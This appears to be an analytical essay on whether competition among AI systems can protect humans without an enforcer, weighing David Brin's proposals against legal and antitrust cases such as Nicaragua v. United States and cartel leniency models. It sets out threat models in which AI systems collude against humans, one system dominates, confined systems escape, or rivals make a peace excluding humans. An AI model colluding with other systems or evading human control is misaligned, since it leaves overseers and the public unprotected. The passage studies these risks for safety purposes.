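# Adversarial institutions without a sovereign: can rivalry among AI systems keep humans safe?

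## The proposal to let AI systems check each other, and the objection from enforcement

Some human institutions protect one person by setting others against each other. Opposing lawyers attack each other's evidence so that a court can reach a sounder verdict. Shops compete, and the customer pays less. Rulers who fear a coup keep several armed or secret services so that each can block the others, a practice political scientists call *counterbalancing*. Crews in charge of nuclear weapons follow a two-person rule so that neither officer can launch alone. These arrangements can work even if the rivals aren't good people, as long as each has a reason to watch or beat the other.

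A state enforces every one of these arrangements. It can disbar the lawyer who takes a bribe from the other side, fine the shops that fix their prices and court-martial the officer who helps a colleague evade the rule. Several writers now propose that artificial intelligence (AI) systems watch and expose each other in the same way, because humans may soon be too slow to do it. But by then the systems might be stronger than any court or police force. Could their rivalry still keep humans safe if nobody were strong enough to punish them?

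In this report, a *sovereign* is an authority strong enough to punish any of the rivals beneath it, usually a state. An *enforcer* is whoever detects and punishes rule-breaking in a given arrangement, such as a sovereign or a club that expels members. *Anarchy* means only that no common enforcer stands above the parties, so two countries that have traded peacefully for a century are still in anarchy with each other. Such parties often keep to an arrangement because it is *self-enforcing*, meaning that each party would be worse off if it broke the arrangement, given what the others would do.

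To *defect* is to break the rules of the arrangement for one's own gain. *Collusion* is secret or tacit cooperation between supposed rivals against the party their rivalry should serve. This *weak third party*, humans in the AI case, cannot defeat any of the rivals on its own. A rival *betrays* a conspiracy when it turns on its fellow conspirators. Betrayal needs a separate term from defection because the weak third party wants fewer defections and more betrayals. A *misaligned* AI is a system that pursues goals its developers and users do not want.

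### Brin's arenas

David Brin, an American science-fiction novelist who trained as a physicist, has pressed the proposal for longer than most. It grew out of his 2000 law-journal article. *Disputation Arenas* identified four "accountability arenas", which are science, democracy, the courts and markets. Scientists, politicians, litigants and capitalists all pursue selfish goals in them, he wrote, but people have spent years adjusting the rules so that they gain less by cheating and the better theory or product wins much of the time. In each arena, adversaries first prepare in private, in the laboratory or in a confidential talk between lawyer and client. They then face a test in front of others, such as a trial, an election or a scientific conference. Brin hoped at the time that the internet would become a fifth arena, but his later writings list sports as the fifth.

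He applied the idea to AI in *Give Every AI a Soul—or Else*, a 2023 WIRED essay. He argues that only accountability has ever curbed thieves, kings and feudal lords, and that societies achieved it by flattening hierarchies and making elites compete under rules against cheating. He expects AI systems to soon act too fast for people to follow. Only other AI systems will be quick enough to catch the ones that lie or cheat, he argues, so people should have AI systems check each other.

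Brin thinks, however, that most experts picture AI in ways that leave no room for rivals. They imagine systems run by a few companies or governments, programs that copy themselves across the network wherever they can, or one machine that absorbs the rest. He likens these pictures to feudalism, chaos and despotism. He would instead offer AI systems incentives to become separate individuals of roughly equal strength, each with a registered name and a "soul kernel", a piece of the program that stays in one identified piece of hardware, though most of the system's work could go on elsewhere. A customer or a rival AI system can check the kernel, like a driving licence, to learn which individual is acting. Brin wants it in hardware because he expects clever systems to forge any identity that consists only of code.

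A system that exposes another's misconduct, and so stops some harm, would be rewarded with more memory, more processing power or access to physical resources. Nobody would have to list the forbidden acts beforehand. In *Can dumb apes plan for future AI demigods?*, a blog post from the same summer, Brin (2023) added an incentive that he called tricky. Systems that grow and also behave benevolently would be allowed to reproduce by dividing into smaller ones, which would keep the competitors at a size where they can compete fairly. As punishment, people, institutions and friendly AI systems would boycott any system that could not show a valid kernel. A system that lost its kernel, for instance through a lawsuit, would have to find a new host whom the public trusts, offer a better version of itself, or operate as an outlaw.

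Brin has little faith in the alternatives. He argues that legislatures are slow and that some countries and firms will always see an advantage in opting out. He considers confinement worse. In the updates to his book *AIlien Minds*, Brin (2026) warned that isolating AI systems gives them an incentive to escape, and that those that succeed will be the ancestors of all later systems. He also intends his scheme to keep working after humans lose authority. In *ChatGPT attempts to summarize and review my new book 'ailien minds!'*, Brin (2026) complained that the chatbot's summary left out how very capable systems could come to hold each other to account "even after the corporations and governments lose control".

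Yann LeCun, one of the pioneers of neural networks, also expects AI to restrain AI, though he doesn't go as far as Brin. He told the podcaster Lex Fridman that an AI system trying to manipulate someone will first have to get past that person's own AI assistant, which will be at least as smart and will work like a spam filter. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) lists this among the premises from which LeCun concludes that catastrophic risks from AI are manageable. His version assumes that people can build an assistant that stays on their side. Brin's proposal is more interesting for the case where some or all of the systems are misaligned, because his rival systems need not be on anyone's side.

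### Checks and balances for machines

A related proposal is modelled on constitutions. *Gaming the Future* (Duettmann 2024), co-written with Mark S. Miller and Christine Peterson, argues that civilisation advances through voluntary cooperation, since people tend to consent only to dealings they expect to gain from, and that artificial minds should join on the same terms. Duettmann, Miller and Peterson distrust any solution that concentrates the capacity for violence without checks, and prefer many parties who monitor each other. Brin gave one of the seminars that shaped the book, so his agreement with them is not fully independent support for either view.

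*Welcome New Players*, the chapter on AI, comes from the Foresight Institute, the non-profit organisation where Duettmann works. It starts from the fear of a *singleton*, one AI system that comes to dominate the world. Such a system's goals might not fit human ones. Even before one existed, a military power that believed a competitor was about to build it would have reason to strike first, whether or not the belief was true. *Welcome New Players* therefore proposes maintaining many AI systems, following the pattern of the United States Constitution. On its reading, James Madison and the other framers gave each office the least power it needed and set the offices against each other, aiming more to avoid tyranny than to create an ideal government.

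Under the proposal, AI systems would respect such a framework out of self-interest. A system that is small compared with all the others combined benefits from their work, so it has an interest in upholding the rules that give it access to that work. But if one entity grows until the rest of the world is not much bigger, the shared expectation of voluntary dealing can collapse. The case for humans also relies on comparative advantage, the economic principle that a party who is better at everything can still gain by specialising and trading for the rest. AI systems might therefore keep trading with people long after people had stopped being best at anything.

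But comparative advantage only compares trade with no trade. The stronger party might do better still by taking what the weaker one has. The chapter comes close to granting this when it says that an AI system's drive to acquire resources is harmless only as long as voluntary cooperation is the only way to satisfy it. Something therefore has to prevent the system from acquiring resources in other ways.

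Even if the framework worked as its designers hoped, AI systems might cooperate against humans. The American constitution depends on politicians being rather bad at conspiring, since they cannot read each other's minds and have trouble making promises that their colleagues can rely on. AI systems may be much better at both. The Foresight Institute chapter points out that two AI systems could examine each other's source code and prove how the other would act, and it warns that such systems might out-cooperate humans. They could settle their disputes by contract, hold each other strictly to the terms, and keep all their dealings with each other voluntary and subject to checks, while acting together as an unchecked government towards humans. The protections that humans built against each other have similarly done little for animals. The chapter, making a different point, attributes human atrocities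 against animals to the lack of a voluntary framework for dealings between species.

Nobody knows how quickly AI systems would reach agreements of this kind. People have something to bargain with as long as they control the computers, and perhaps they could use that time to secure decent terms. If they later lost that control, they would again face the problem of enforcing those terms.

### Who is the referee?

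Brin argues that because regulated rivalry has restrained powerful people, it may also restrain powerful machines. The objection from enforcement is that the arenas he cites combine rivals who have opposed interests with an enforcer those rivals cannot defeat. Science fits this description least well, since journals, universities and funders do most of the policing, but they too work under a state's law. An enforcer punishes cheats and also makes collusion dangerous, because a nervous conspirator has somebody to confess to. The success of rivalry under an enforcer is therefore little evidence of what rivalry would do by itself. If AI systems become stronger than any human authority, there would still be rivals but no such enforcer, and the historical evidence would no longer apply.

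Some arrangements are self-enforcing, and rivalry among AI systems might be one of them, so it could still work without an enforcer. But the argument for it would then have to rest on those arrangements instead of on courts and markets.

Brin has one example that seems to point the other way. *Disputation Arenas* opens with a four-way stop, where drivers take turns by nods and glances "without any authority figures present to enforce obedience". But those drivers are still subject to a licensing office, traffic police and courts that award damages, and Brin himself remarks that the four-way stop fails in some cultures. Some of the order there is surely self-enforcing, since a collision would hurt both drivers, but that does not protect a pedestrian, whom either driver could hit with little damage to the car.

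Brin accepts the premise of the objection. When a reader of his blog wrote in 2023 that "competitive games need rules and referees", he replied that he agreed at all levels, and that this was his point. The Potomac Institute, an American think tank, quotes him in its summary of a talk as saying that in all of human history only regulated competition has brought the benefits of competition. Over the years, he has given different answers about who would regulate the AI systems.

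In the WIRED essay he declined to design courts or police for "cybernetic immortals" and relied on the boycott. A boycott can enforce rules without a sovereign, but only if the outlaw wants something the boycotters have, such as money, electricity or computing time, and cannot steal it or get it from other outlaws. Techstrong TV's *The 50-Year Mistake* (2026), an interview, presents him as calling for a mandatory digital licence for every AI agent. Somebody must be able to impose that mandate. If a government does, this version depends on an ordinary sovereign and works only as long as governments can make AI systems obey.

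Brin (2026) came nearest to a direct reply in *Contemplating Artificial Intelligence*. He wrote that "some entity has to create the regulations" because competitive systems quickly dissolve without them. Humans use politics for this. AI systems, he suggested, might decide to create "just barely enough overmind" to supervise their own competition and otherwise leave it alone.

An overmind strong enough to do this would be a sovereign, made by the rivals for their own purposes. Brin thinks they might choose it because they will study history and see that open, competitive societies have far outproduced hierarchies. They may also look at an apparently empty cosmos and infer that civilisations stagnate when they settle into rigid hierarchy. Perhaps they will choose it, but the benefit he describes goes to the whole society, while a single system deciding whether to cheat weighs its own gain.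 This is why competitive arenas need rules. An AI civilisation could also be open and inventive among its members while excluding humans. Brin says that continuing the experiment would mean including humans to whatever extent they are capable, but he does not show that the AI systems would have to agree. He wrote in 2023 that some AI will certainly try to cheat, and that at some point "you must trust your children".

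The lack of an enforcer also causes problems in the details of the scheme. Someone has to check whether an accusation is true before rewarding the accuser, or slander will be rewarded as much as honest reporting. Whoever gives the reward has to own the memory and processors it consists of. Someone also has to split up any competitor that grows too large and refuses to divide. While people run the data centres, they can do these jobs, but then humans are the enforcer and the AI systems are their informants. Once people no longer run the data centres, the jobs fall to the competing AI systems, each of which has a stake in the verdict.

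### Three ways for rivalry to fail

Without an enforcer, the weak third party can lose if the rivals collude, if one of them wins, or if they make a peace that leaves the third party out.

Brin's rewards are meant to deter collusion. Two AI systems that should report each other might agree to keep quiet, and a reward for whistle-blowing gives each an incentive to break the agreement. That incentive disappears if nobody can be relied on to provide the reward, or if the two systems can offer each other more. Eric Drexler, an engineer who favours many specialised AI systems over one general agent, argues that designers can readily avoid collusion.

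One AI system could come to dominate the others without any conspiracy, because competition produces winners. Markets and elections protect the public partly because an authority can break up a dominant firm or call another election. Without such an authority, the winner of a single contest might stay in power permanently, and humans would have no rival left to set against it. Brin's demand for competitors of equal strength is a safeguard against this, as is the Foresight proposal that every entity stay small relative to the rest.

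In a peace that leaves humans out, the AI systems stay separate and roughly equal, none of them cheats, and an inspector would find no secret deals. They carefully police the harms that each of them objects to, such as sabotage, stolen computing power and broken contracts. They do not police harm to humans, because no AI system loses by it and humans cannot penalize them for it.

Guarding against one of these failures can make another more likely. Making AI systems equally strong makes it harder for one to defeat the others, but it also gives them a strong reason to make a deal. Cutting off communication between them hinders collusion, but it also hinders alliances against a system that is trying to defeat the rest. Neither measure prevents the systems from making a peace that excludes humans. To prevent that, they would need their own reason to treat harm to a human as a breach of the rules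 between them. Brin's scheme gives them one as long as humans help decide what counts as misconduct and have something the AI systems want.

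## Courts: what the state adds to a contest between lawyers

The courts are the easiest of Brin's arenas to analyze, because a lawsuit proceeds in steps and it is fairly clear who does the work at each one. Suppose a fruit grower in the United States believes that a weedkiller ruined her orchard and that the manufacturer knew it could. She sues the company for $400,000.

### From complaint to payment

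The grower's lawyer writes a complaint, files it and has it delivered to the company. She does this without being pushed because she wants the money. The company would rather stay away, but it sends lawyers because a court can enter a *default judgment* against a defendant who ignores the case, and the grower would then win without a contest.

Each side next collects the evidence that helps it. The grower pays for soil tests, while the company looks for signs of frost or disease. Neither will volunteer evidence that hurts it, and the most important document may be a laboratory report in the company's files. American courts therefore make each side hand over relevant documents that the other requests, a procedure called *discovery*. The grower's lawyer has good reason to suspect that such a report exists and to ask for it, but he can't search the company's offices. If the company shreds the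 report, the judge can fine it, let the jury presume that the report would have hurt the company's case or, in serious cases, decide the suit for the grower.

At the trial, the company's chemist testifies that nobody knew of any danger. Rivalry is most useful here, because a lawyer who has prepared for months will catch contradictions that a judge would miss. But the chemist may be testifying only because a subpoena ordered him to, and lying under oath is the crime of perjury. Prosecutors seldom charge witnesses in civil suits, so this threat may be weaker than it sounds. Without it, though, a witness whom the other side caught lying would face no penalty beyond losing the argument.

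The judge might also order the company to stop selling the weedkiller until the trial ends. If the company keeps selling it, the grower will gladly report the sales, but she can't stop them. The judge can hold the company in *contempt of court* and impose a fine that grows every day, or jail the managers responsible until they obey.

The company could try to bribe the people who run the contest. It might secretly pay the grower's lawyer to ask weak questions, and she would probably not notice, since she hired him because she doesn't know the law. A lawyer who takes such a payment risks prosecution and the loss of his licence, which is valuable because the state punishes people who practise without one. The company might also be able to bribe the judge or a juror for less than $400,000. The rivalry gives some protection, because each side wants to expose the other's bribes. But a side that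 discovers a bribe needs an honest prosecutor or higher court to report it to, and without one its obvious response would be to offer a larger bribe.

Suppose the jury awards the full sum and the company refuses to pay. The grower's lawyer can trace the company's bank accounts and warehouses. A court can then order the bank to hand over the money, or send an officer to seize and sell the company's property, which lawyers call *execution* of the judgment. If guards block the warehouse, the officer can bring the police. Most losing defendants pay without being forced, because they know the court would send the officer. The earlier penalties also depend on this enforcement, since a default judgment or a fine for shredding documents is only a debt until somebody can collect it.

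### Why opposed interests help

However, it is the opposing side, not the state, that finds the contradictions in the chemist's testimony. Emons and Fluet modelled what an opponent adds in *Accuracy versus Falsification Costs*. In their model, an arbiter can decide a case on what he already believes or hear one or both parties first. He wants an accurate decision without spending too much on the procedure, and the parties can misrepresent the evidence in their own favour, at a cost. Each party distorts the evidence less when both testify than when it testifies alone. The arbiter hears both parties if testimony is cheap, one if it is more expensive and neither if it is very expensive.

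A much simpler calculation shows how an opponent can have this effect. Say a party exaggerates by an amount *d*, the arbiter gives its testimony a weight *w*, and faking the evidence costs *cd*²/2, so that big lies cost disproportionately more than small ones. The party gains *wd* from exaggerating and does best at *d* = *w*/*c*. If it testifies alone, *w* is 1 and it exaggerates by 1/*c*. If the arbiter averages two testimonies, each has a weight of one half, so each party exaggerates half as much. The two exaggerations also pull in opposite directions, so they cancel out.

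But the lies grow without limit as *c* approaches zero. An opponent who checks the evidence raises the part of *c* that comes from the work of making a forgery convincing, but can't impose the punishment that makes up the rest.

Other models differ on whether a contest is better than an *inquisitorial* procedure, in which the judge investigates the case himself. Shin, in *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration*, found the contest strictly superior, even if the arbitrator is on average as well informed as the two parties. Kobayashi and Froeb (2000), in *Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes*, found that neither procedure dominates. In their model, each rival presents the most favourable piece of evidence it has found and the court works from the difference between these extremes, while an ideal inquisitor takes the average of a sample. The rivals know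 more, but the inquisitor is neutral. Working from extremes also seems risky when one rival is much richer, because a company that can pay for fifty studies will probably find a more lopsided one than a grower who can pay for two.

The experimental evidence is thin. Guerra, Massenot and colleagues (2022) knew of only a few earlier experiments that compared the two systems. Those experiments measured how much relevant information came out and how accurate the decisions were, but they left out deterrence, out-of-court settlement and the costs of a trial.

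The parties in these models argue because one of them will lose something by the arbiter's decision. If the loser could ignore the decision, neither party would have much reason to spend money on persuading the arbiter. The parties must also want opposite decisions, which real litigants sometimes do not.

### When both sides want the same fact hidden

Suppose a passenger sues the friend who was driving when their car hit a tree. The friend's insurer will pay any damages, so both want the passenger to win. The driver admits that she was looking at her phone. Neither mentions that the passenger had hurt his back skiing a month earlier. Lawyers call this a *collusive suit*. It has two parties, two lawyers and perhaps a cross-examination, but nobody in the room gains from revealing the earlier injury. The judge may even be worse off than with no contest at all. A real opponent would have mentioned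 an earlier injury, so he would normally infer from the driver's silence that she had found none.

A judge who finds that the parties have no real dispute can dismiss the suit, and a prosecutor can charge both parties with fraud. The insurer usually takes over the driver's defence, since it stands to lose the money. This puts a real opponent back in the case, but it works only because the insurer learns of the suit and has a right to take part.

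Some such cooperation is legal. The weedkiller company might offer the grower $600,000 to drop her suit and keep the laboratory report secret. She gets more than she asked for and the company goes on selling, while other growers lose their orchards. Some American states restrict secret settlements that conceal a public danger, because the opposing parties can't be relied on to reveal it. If rival AI systems agreed to keep quiet about each other, humans, like the other growers, could be harmed by a deal they had no part in.

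### Nicaragua v. United States

Disputes between states show how a court works without the power to compel them. The International Court of Justice (ICJ), the United Nations court in The Hague, can hear a dispute only if the states involved have consented. They can consent for a single case, through a treaty clause, or through a general declaration that covers future disputes with other states that have made one. *The World Court's Enforcement Dilemma* (Garay, Hathaway and Zhang, 2025) counted seventy-four states with such declarations.

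In April 1984, Nicaragua sued the United States at the International Court of Justice. The United States was backing the contras, an armed movement fighting the Nicaraguan government. The court ruled on 27 June 1986. According to its press summary, *Military and Paramilitary Activities in and against Nicaragua* (1986), the judges found by twelve votes to three that the United States had unlawfully intervened in Nicaragua by training, arming and financing the contras, and had unlawfully used force by attacking ports and a naval base. People paid by an American agency had also mined Nicaraguan harbours, and the judges held by fourteen votes to one that the United States had broken the law by failing to warn shipping of the mines. They told it to stop and to pay reparation, and left the amount to be decided later.

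By then the United States had withdrawn from the case, having contested the court's jurisdiction and lost in November 1984. The ICJ's rules do not allow an automatic win against an absent party, so the judges had to satisfy themselves that Nicaragua's claim was sound. Five witnesses testified for Nicaragua and nobody cross-examined them. The judges in effect did part of the absent opponent's job. They treated press reports with caution, gave special weight to official statements that went against the speaker's own government, and consulted a State Department booklet that the United States had never formally submitted. A court that can't compel a defendant to appear may therefore lack both a contest between lawyers and the means to enforce its judgment.

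Consent also limited the law the judges could apply. The American declaration excluded disputes under multilateral treaties unless every affected treaty party joined the case. El Salvador was affected and had not joined, so the judges set aside Nicaragua's claims under the United Nations Charter and relied on customary international law.

The United States rejected the judgment and kept supporting the contras. Under the Charter, a state that wins a case can ask the Security Council to enforce the judgment. Nicaragua asked, but in October 1986 the United States, as a permanent member, vetoed a resolution that called for compliance. Garay and colleagues report that the council has never used its power to enforce a judgment, and they think the prospect of a veto is an important reason. In 1991, a new Nicaraguan government dropped the claim before the court had set the amount of compensation.

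Julia Sebutinde, a judge at the court, describes compliance as voluntary and enforcement as political. Domestic courts can face a similar problem, because a judge who rules against the government depends on the government to obey. The political scientists Staton and Moore argue against rigidly separating domestic politics, as hierarchy, from international politics, as anarchy. The grower's suit was an easier case because the state was stronger than either party and had no stake in the outcome.

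### Why many states comply anyway

Nicaragua's experience is not typical. Garay and colleagues cite a 2004 study by the legal scholar Constanze Schulte, who found open and wilful defiance of the court's judgments in only four cases. Even in those, later compliance, partial compliance or changed circumstances softened the effects of the defiance.

Paulson (2004), in *Compliance With Final Judgments of the International Court of Justice Since 1987*, used a stricter standard, counting a state as complying if it accepted the judgment as final and carried out its obligations reasonably and in good faith. By his count, states complied fully with 80 percent of decisions from 1946 to 1987, but only 60 percent of those from 1987 to 2004. He found significant efforts to comply with every judgment in the later period, so the percentages depend heavily on where one draws the line between full and partial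 compliance. That line is hard to draw because a government's declarations may not match its conduct and a ruling's effects may appear years later.

Compliance is worse with *provisional measures*, the binding orders that the court issues while a case is running. Garay and colleagues cite an estimate that compliance with them is about 50 percent and falling. Such orders often concern fighting already under way. In 2022, for example, the court ordered Russia to suspend its invasion of Ukraine, and Russia refused.

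Even so, states that nobody could force have obeyed most of the court's judgments. If their reasons also applied to disputes over survival, a court might protect a weak party even without an enforcer. One suggested reason is consent. Shigeru Oda, a judge at the court for over 25 years, believed that states would readily obey when both had agreed to submit a particular dispute, but would resist when an opponent sued them under an earlier general commitment. Llamzon (2007), in *Jurisdiction and Compliance in Recent Decisions of the International Court of Justice*, tested this on judgments after *Nicaragua* in which the winner complained of non-compliance. He found that how the court had obtained jurisdiction predicted compliance poorly, and that states had complied substantially, if imperfectly, with almost all of its decisions.

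But even the unwilling defendants had consented once, and states are careful about what they consent to. According to Llamzon, most declarations contain strong reservations, and Britain was the only permanent member of the Security Council that still had a declaration. States can therefore keep many of their most dangerous disputes away from the court, which probably makes its record look better than it otherwise would. A state that expected a court to rule on its survival would have little reason to consent, or to leave its earlier consent in place.

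A state may also comply to protect its reputation. If it ignores a judgment, other states will be less willing to settle later disputes with it in court, and its allies may withdraw their help. It will therefore accept a loss smaller than the value of this future cooperation. Since February 2026, the court's rules have made states' reports on their compliance with provisional measures public (Open Legal Blog Archive, *The ICJ's New Rules on Provisional Measures Reports*, 2026), giving other governments more information for judging a state's compliance.

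Reputation has a mixed record in wartime. In January 2024, the International Court of Justice ordered Israel to take all measures within its power to prevent genocide in Gaza, without deciding whether genocide had occurred. Alexianu (2024), in *Why the ICJ's Provisional Measures Matter Even If Israel Doesn't Immediately Comply*, expected pressure to work better on Israel than it had on Russia, because Israel cared about its reputation and relied on Western allies. In 2025, Garay and colleagues reported that Israel had not complied, despite three orders. Reputation should matter even less in a fight for survival, because a state that expects compliance to destroy it has no future dealings to protect, and a state that expects to eliminate its rivals won't need their good opinion.

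The third explanation is that the stakes are often low compared with the damage a fight would do. *Adjudicating in anarchy*, by Ginsburg and Richard McAdams, illustrates this with a game called Hawk/Dove. Suppose two equally strong states claim a territory worth 10 to each, and the loser of a war would suffer damage of 30. If both fight, each has an even chance of gaining 10 or losing 30, an average of −10. A state that yields gets 0. Each wants the other to yield but would rather yield than fight. After a ruling awards the territory to one of them, both expect the winner to stand firm, so the state that lost the case yields. In 1872, an arbitration panel with no power to enforce its decision ordered Britain to pay the United States $15.5 million for the damage done by the *Alabama*, a British-built warship that had fought for the Confederacy, and Britain paid.

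If the damage from losing were only 4, fighting would bring each state an average of 3, which is better than yielding, so both would fight whatever the court ruled. They would also fight if the damage remained 30 but the prize were worth more than that, as a state's survival presumably is. *Adjudicating in anarchy* treats the use of force as the court's limit.

Unequal power makes the game worse for the weaker side. A state that is almost certain to win a war expects to gain nearly the whole prize at little risk, so it has reason to fight even over something small. A court's ruling can't make it expect resistance that the weaker state can't offer. Humans facing much stronger AI systems therefore might not be safe leaving even a small dispute to a court without an enforcer.

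Garay and colleagues propose that other states make up for the missing enforcer. They argue that a state's duty to obey the court is owed to all states, so any of them may take countermeasures against one that refuses, even if the original dispute did not concern them. A weak claimant would then have more than a ruling to rely on, but it would still need other states that are together strong enough to hurt the offender and willing to accept losses on its behalf.

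## Markets: how antitrust law keeps competitors from joining forces

Unlike opposing litigants, who usually want opposite verdicts, competing firms would all earn more if they all charged more. They therefore always have a reason to cooperate at the expense of their customers, the weak third party in a market. A single household or builder can do little to resist. A *cartel* is an agreement among competitors to fix prices, divide up customers or limit output. *Antitrust law*, which Europeans call competition law, forbids most cartels.

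Suppose two companies make all the cement in a remote valley, and each tonne costs them $60 to make. If they compete, each undercuts the other until both charge about $60 and earn only enough to stay in business. If they agree to charge $100, builders buy 10,000 tonnes a month and the companies share a monthly profit of $400,000.

The agreement also gives each company a reason to break it. If one company charged $99, it could take every customer and earn $390,000 that month instead of $200,000. The economist George Stigler argued in 1964 that such secret price cuts make cartels unstable, and many economists concluded that cartels would inevitably fail. If they were right, builders would hardly need a state to protect them, because the conspirators would soon undercut each other.

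### When a cartel is worth keeping

A firm deciding whether to undercut its rivals weighs one month of higher profit against the profit it would lose in later months. Suppose *n* equal firms share a total profit of π each month. A firm that undercuts the others takes all of π for one month. The others then cut their prices to cost, and no firm makes a profit after that. The *discount factor* δ is the value today of a dollar that arrives one month later. If δ is 0.9, a dollar next month is worth 90 cents now, and a dollar the month after is worth 81 cents.

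A firm that keeps to the cartel earns π/*n* in every period, which is worth

π/*n* × (1 + δ + δ² + …) = π / (*n*(1 − δ)).

It has no reason to undercut if this is at least as much as the π it could take at once:

π / (*n*(1 − δ)) ≥ π, so 1 − δ ≤ 1/*n*, and δ ≥ 1 − 1/*n*.

Two firms therefore need a δ of at least 0.5, and ten firms need 0.9. With more members, each gets a smaller share of the cartel's profit, but a firm that undercuts still takes the whole market. *What Determines Cartel Success?* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2006), a survey of research on cartels, uses an equivalent condition.

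In this model, nobody has to enforce the punishment for betraying the cartel. Once one company sells at cost, the other can't earn anything by charging more, so prices stay low. Both companies expect any betrayal to lead to these low prices, so they keep to the cartel without outside enforcement.

The discount factor also depends on how long a firm can undercut before the others notice. At an interest rate of 10 percent a year, δ is about 0.90 if they take a year to notice, which is just enough to sustain a cartel of ten firms. If they take two years, δ falls to 0.82 and the cartel can have at most five members. If they take a month, it could have more than a hundred. Real cartels therefore put a lot of effort into watching their members. Some sell everything through a joint agency, so no member can set its own price. Most members of a European cartonboard cartel sent regular reports on their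 orders and sales to Fides, a company in Zurich, which sent back the combined totals.

There is some evidence that patience matters as the formula predicts. *Price-Fixing Hits Home*, Levenstein and Suslow's study of over 500 cartels that the United States prosecuted between 1961 and 2013, found that cartels were more likely to break up when real interest rates were high. In their work on international cartels, however, market interest rates had no apparent effect on otherwise stable cartels, but collusion was hard to maintain when a member was close to bankruptcy and so had little reason to care about future profits.

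The formula assumes that all firms have the same costs and enough capacity to serve the whole market, that customers always buy from the cheapest, and that no outsider enters. It also assumes that nobody knows when the market will end. If the companies knew which month would be the last, each would undercut in that month, so neither would have anything to lose by undercutting in the month before. The same reasoning applies to every earlier month, so the agreement would fail from the start.

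Even where the condition holds, the firms may go on competing, because each will raise its price only if it believes the others will follow. Chile's three largest pharmacy chains were undercutting each other in late 2006, before they began to collude. *Equilibrium Transition and Cartel Formation* (2026) studies how they made the change and distinguishes two doubts such firms face. They have to find out whether their procedure for raising prices works, and even once they know it does, they can't be sure their rivals will take part in the next increase.

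### What a fine adds

Now suppose the cement companies live under an antitrust authority, and each expects to lose 0.2π in fines for every period in which the cartel operates. This could be a one-in-ten chance of a fine of 2π, or $800,000. A company that keeps to the agreement now earns 0.5π − 0.2π = 0.3π a period. One that undercuts takes π, but it still risks the fine for that period, so it expects 0.8π. The cartel holds if

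0.3π / (1 − δ) ≥ 0.8π, so 1 − δ ≤ 0.375, and δ ≥ 0.625.

The threshold rises from 0.5 to 0.625 because the fine reduces the profit from colluding by a larger fraction than it reduces the profit from undercutting.

Under a *leniency programme*, the authority spares the first cartel member that confesses. Suppose a company that undercuts its partner also reports the cartel and escapes the fine. It then keeps the whole of π, and the condition becomes

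0.3π / (1 − δ) ≥ π, so 1 − δ ≤ 0.3, and δ ≥ 0.7.

If the companies' discount factor is between 0.5 and 0.7, their cartel would hold without a state but not under this one. If the expected fine were 0.5π, colluding would earn nothing, and the cartel would fail however patient the companies were. But immunity is often incomplete. In the United States, for example, a firm that confesses can still owe damages to its customers. If it expected to pay 0.1π in damages, the threshold would fall from 0.7 to about 0.67.

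These calculations assume that the companies resume the cartel after paying the fine. The survey by Levenstein and Suslow cites an estimate that American prosecutors indicted 1,300 firms for price-fixing between 1962 and 1980 and that roughly 14 percent were repeat offenders.

The calculations also leave out each company's fear that its partner will confess first. Only the first to confess gets full immunity, and once one company confesses, the other's one-in-ten chance of paying $800,000 becomes a near certainty. Two companies that would both prefer to stay silent may therefore race each other to confess.

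A conspirator has reason to confess only if the authority can fine the others and will keep its promise of leniency. This matters for proposals to extend leniency to AI systems, which might fix prices or make other secret deals, in works such as *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026).

Firms also choose carefully what to confess. The French chemical company Rhône-Poulenc, already in trouble over a cartel in vitamins, gave evidence about another in methionine, a feed additive. It didn't mention a third, in the chemical methylglucamine, for which the European Commission later fined it. Levenstein and Suslow point out in *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do* (2010) that the methionine cartel no longer had much effect on prices, because the large producer Monsanto had refused to join. By contrast, the two members of the methylglucamine cartel controlled the entire world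 market. Leniency may therefore work best on cartels that were already failing.

### Do fines and leniency work?

The United States has had a leniency programme since 1978, but the early version was vague about who would qualify, and only about one firm applied each year. In 1993, the Department of Justice promised automatic immunity from fines and prison to the first cartel member to confess before an investigation began. Applications rose to about two a month. The increase shows that conspirators wanted the immunity, but it could mean that the authorities were catching more cartels or that there were more cartels to catch.

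Hidden cartels can't be counted, so Miller (2009), in *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement*, modelled how the number of discovered cartels should change. If leniency helps detection, discoveries should jump soon after the programme begins. If it also deters firms from forming new cartels, discoveries should later fall because there are fewer to find. He tested this on all the charges the department had brought over twenty years. Borrell, García and colleagues (2022), in *Cartel destabilization effect of leniency programs*, report that his data covered 207 cartels discovered between 1985 and 2005, and that he allowed for national income, the department's budget and the level of fines. Discoveries peaked after the programme began and then fell, which is consistent with both better detection and more deterrence.

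But discoveries would also fall if the remaining cartels had learned to hide better. And because the study covers only one country, it is hard to separate the programme's effect from other changes in the 1990s. Miller suggested that comparing countries would give firmer results.

Borrell and colleagues compared the European Union, which introduced a leniency programme in 1996, with Spain, which introduced one in 2008. Each could serve as a comparison for the other while only one had the programme. They found that the average lifetime of detected cartels roughly doubled in the short run and halved in the long run.

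A doubling in the average duration of detected cartels may be a sign that leniency is working, even though it looks like failure. When confession becomes attractive, the weakest cartels collapse at once, and the authorities then draw their cases from sturdier ones that have already lasted for years. The average falls later, as firms form fewer cartels and leave them sooner. Because the comparison covers only detected cartels, it can't show whether leniency makes the most stable cartels, which nobody has found, even more stable.

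Other results are mixed. An earlier study of 61 European cases did not find the pattern that theory predicts. In laboratory experiments, leniency generally reduces the number of cartels, but in some experiments the cartels that still formed charged higher prices. In theory, leniency could even encourage collusion if firms expect to reduce their penalties by confessing.

The threat of a fine had a clearer effect on road builders in the Swiss canton of Ticino. According to *A Machine Learning Approach for Flagging Incomplete Bid-rigging Cartels* (2020), every firm in the market took part in a cartel that rigged all public and private contracts for more than five years and raised prices by over 30 percent. In April 2004, Switzerland introduced fines for cartels but gave firms a year to adapt. The Ticino firms stopped just before the fines took effect. They may have had other reasons to stop,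 but the timing makes the fines a very likely cause.

The Ticino case also shows how convincing fake competition can be. The officials who paid for the roads could see several firms bidding for a contract but not the agreement behind the bids, much as a judge in a collusive suit sees two lawyers arguing. *Swimming in Dark Water* (2026) concludes that sophisticated cartels can imitate competition well enough to pass tests that compare bids with costs, and that information from insiders remains one of the best ways to expose them.

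### How long cartels last without being caught

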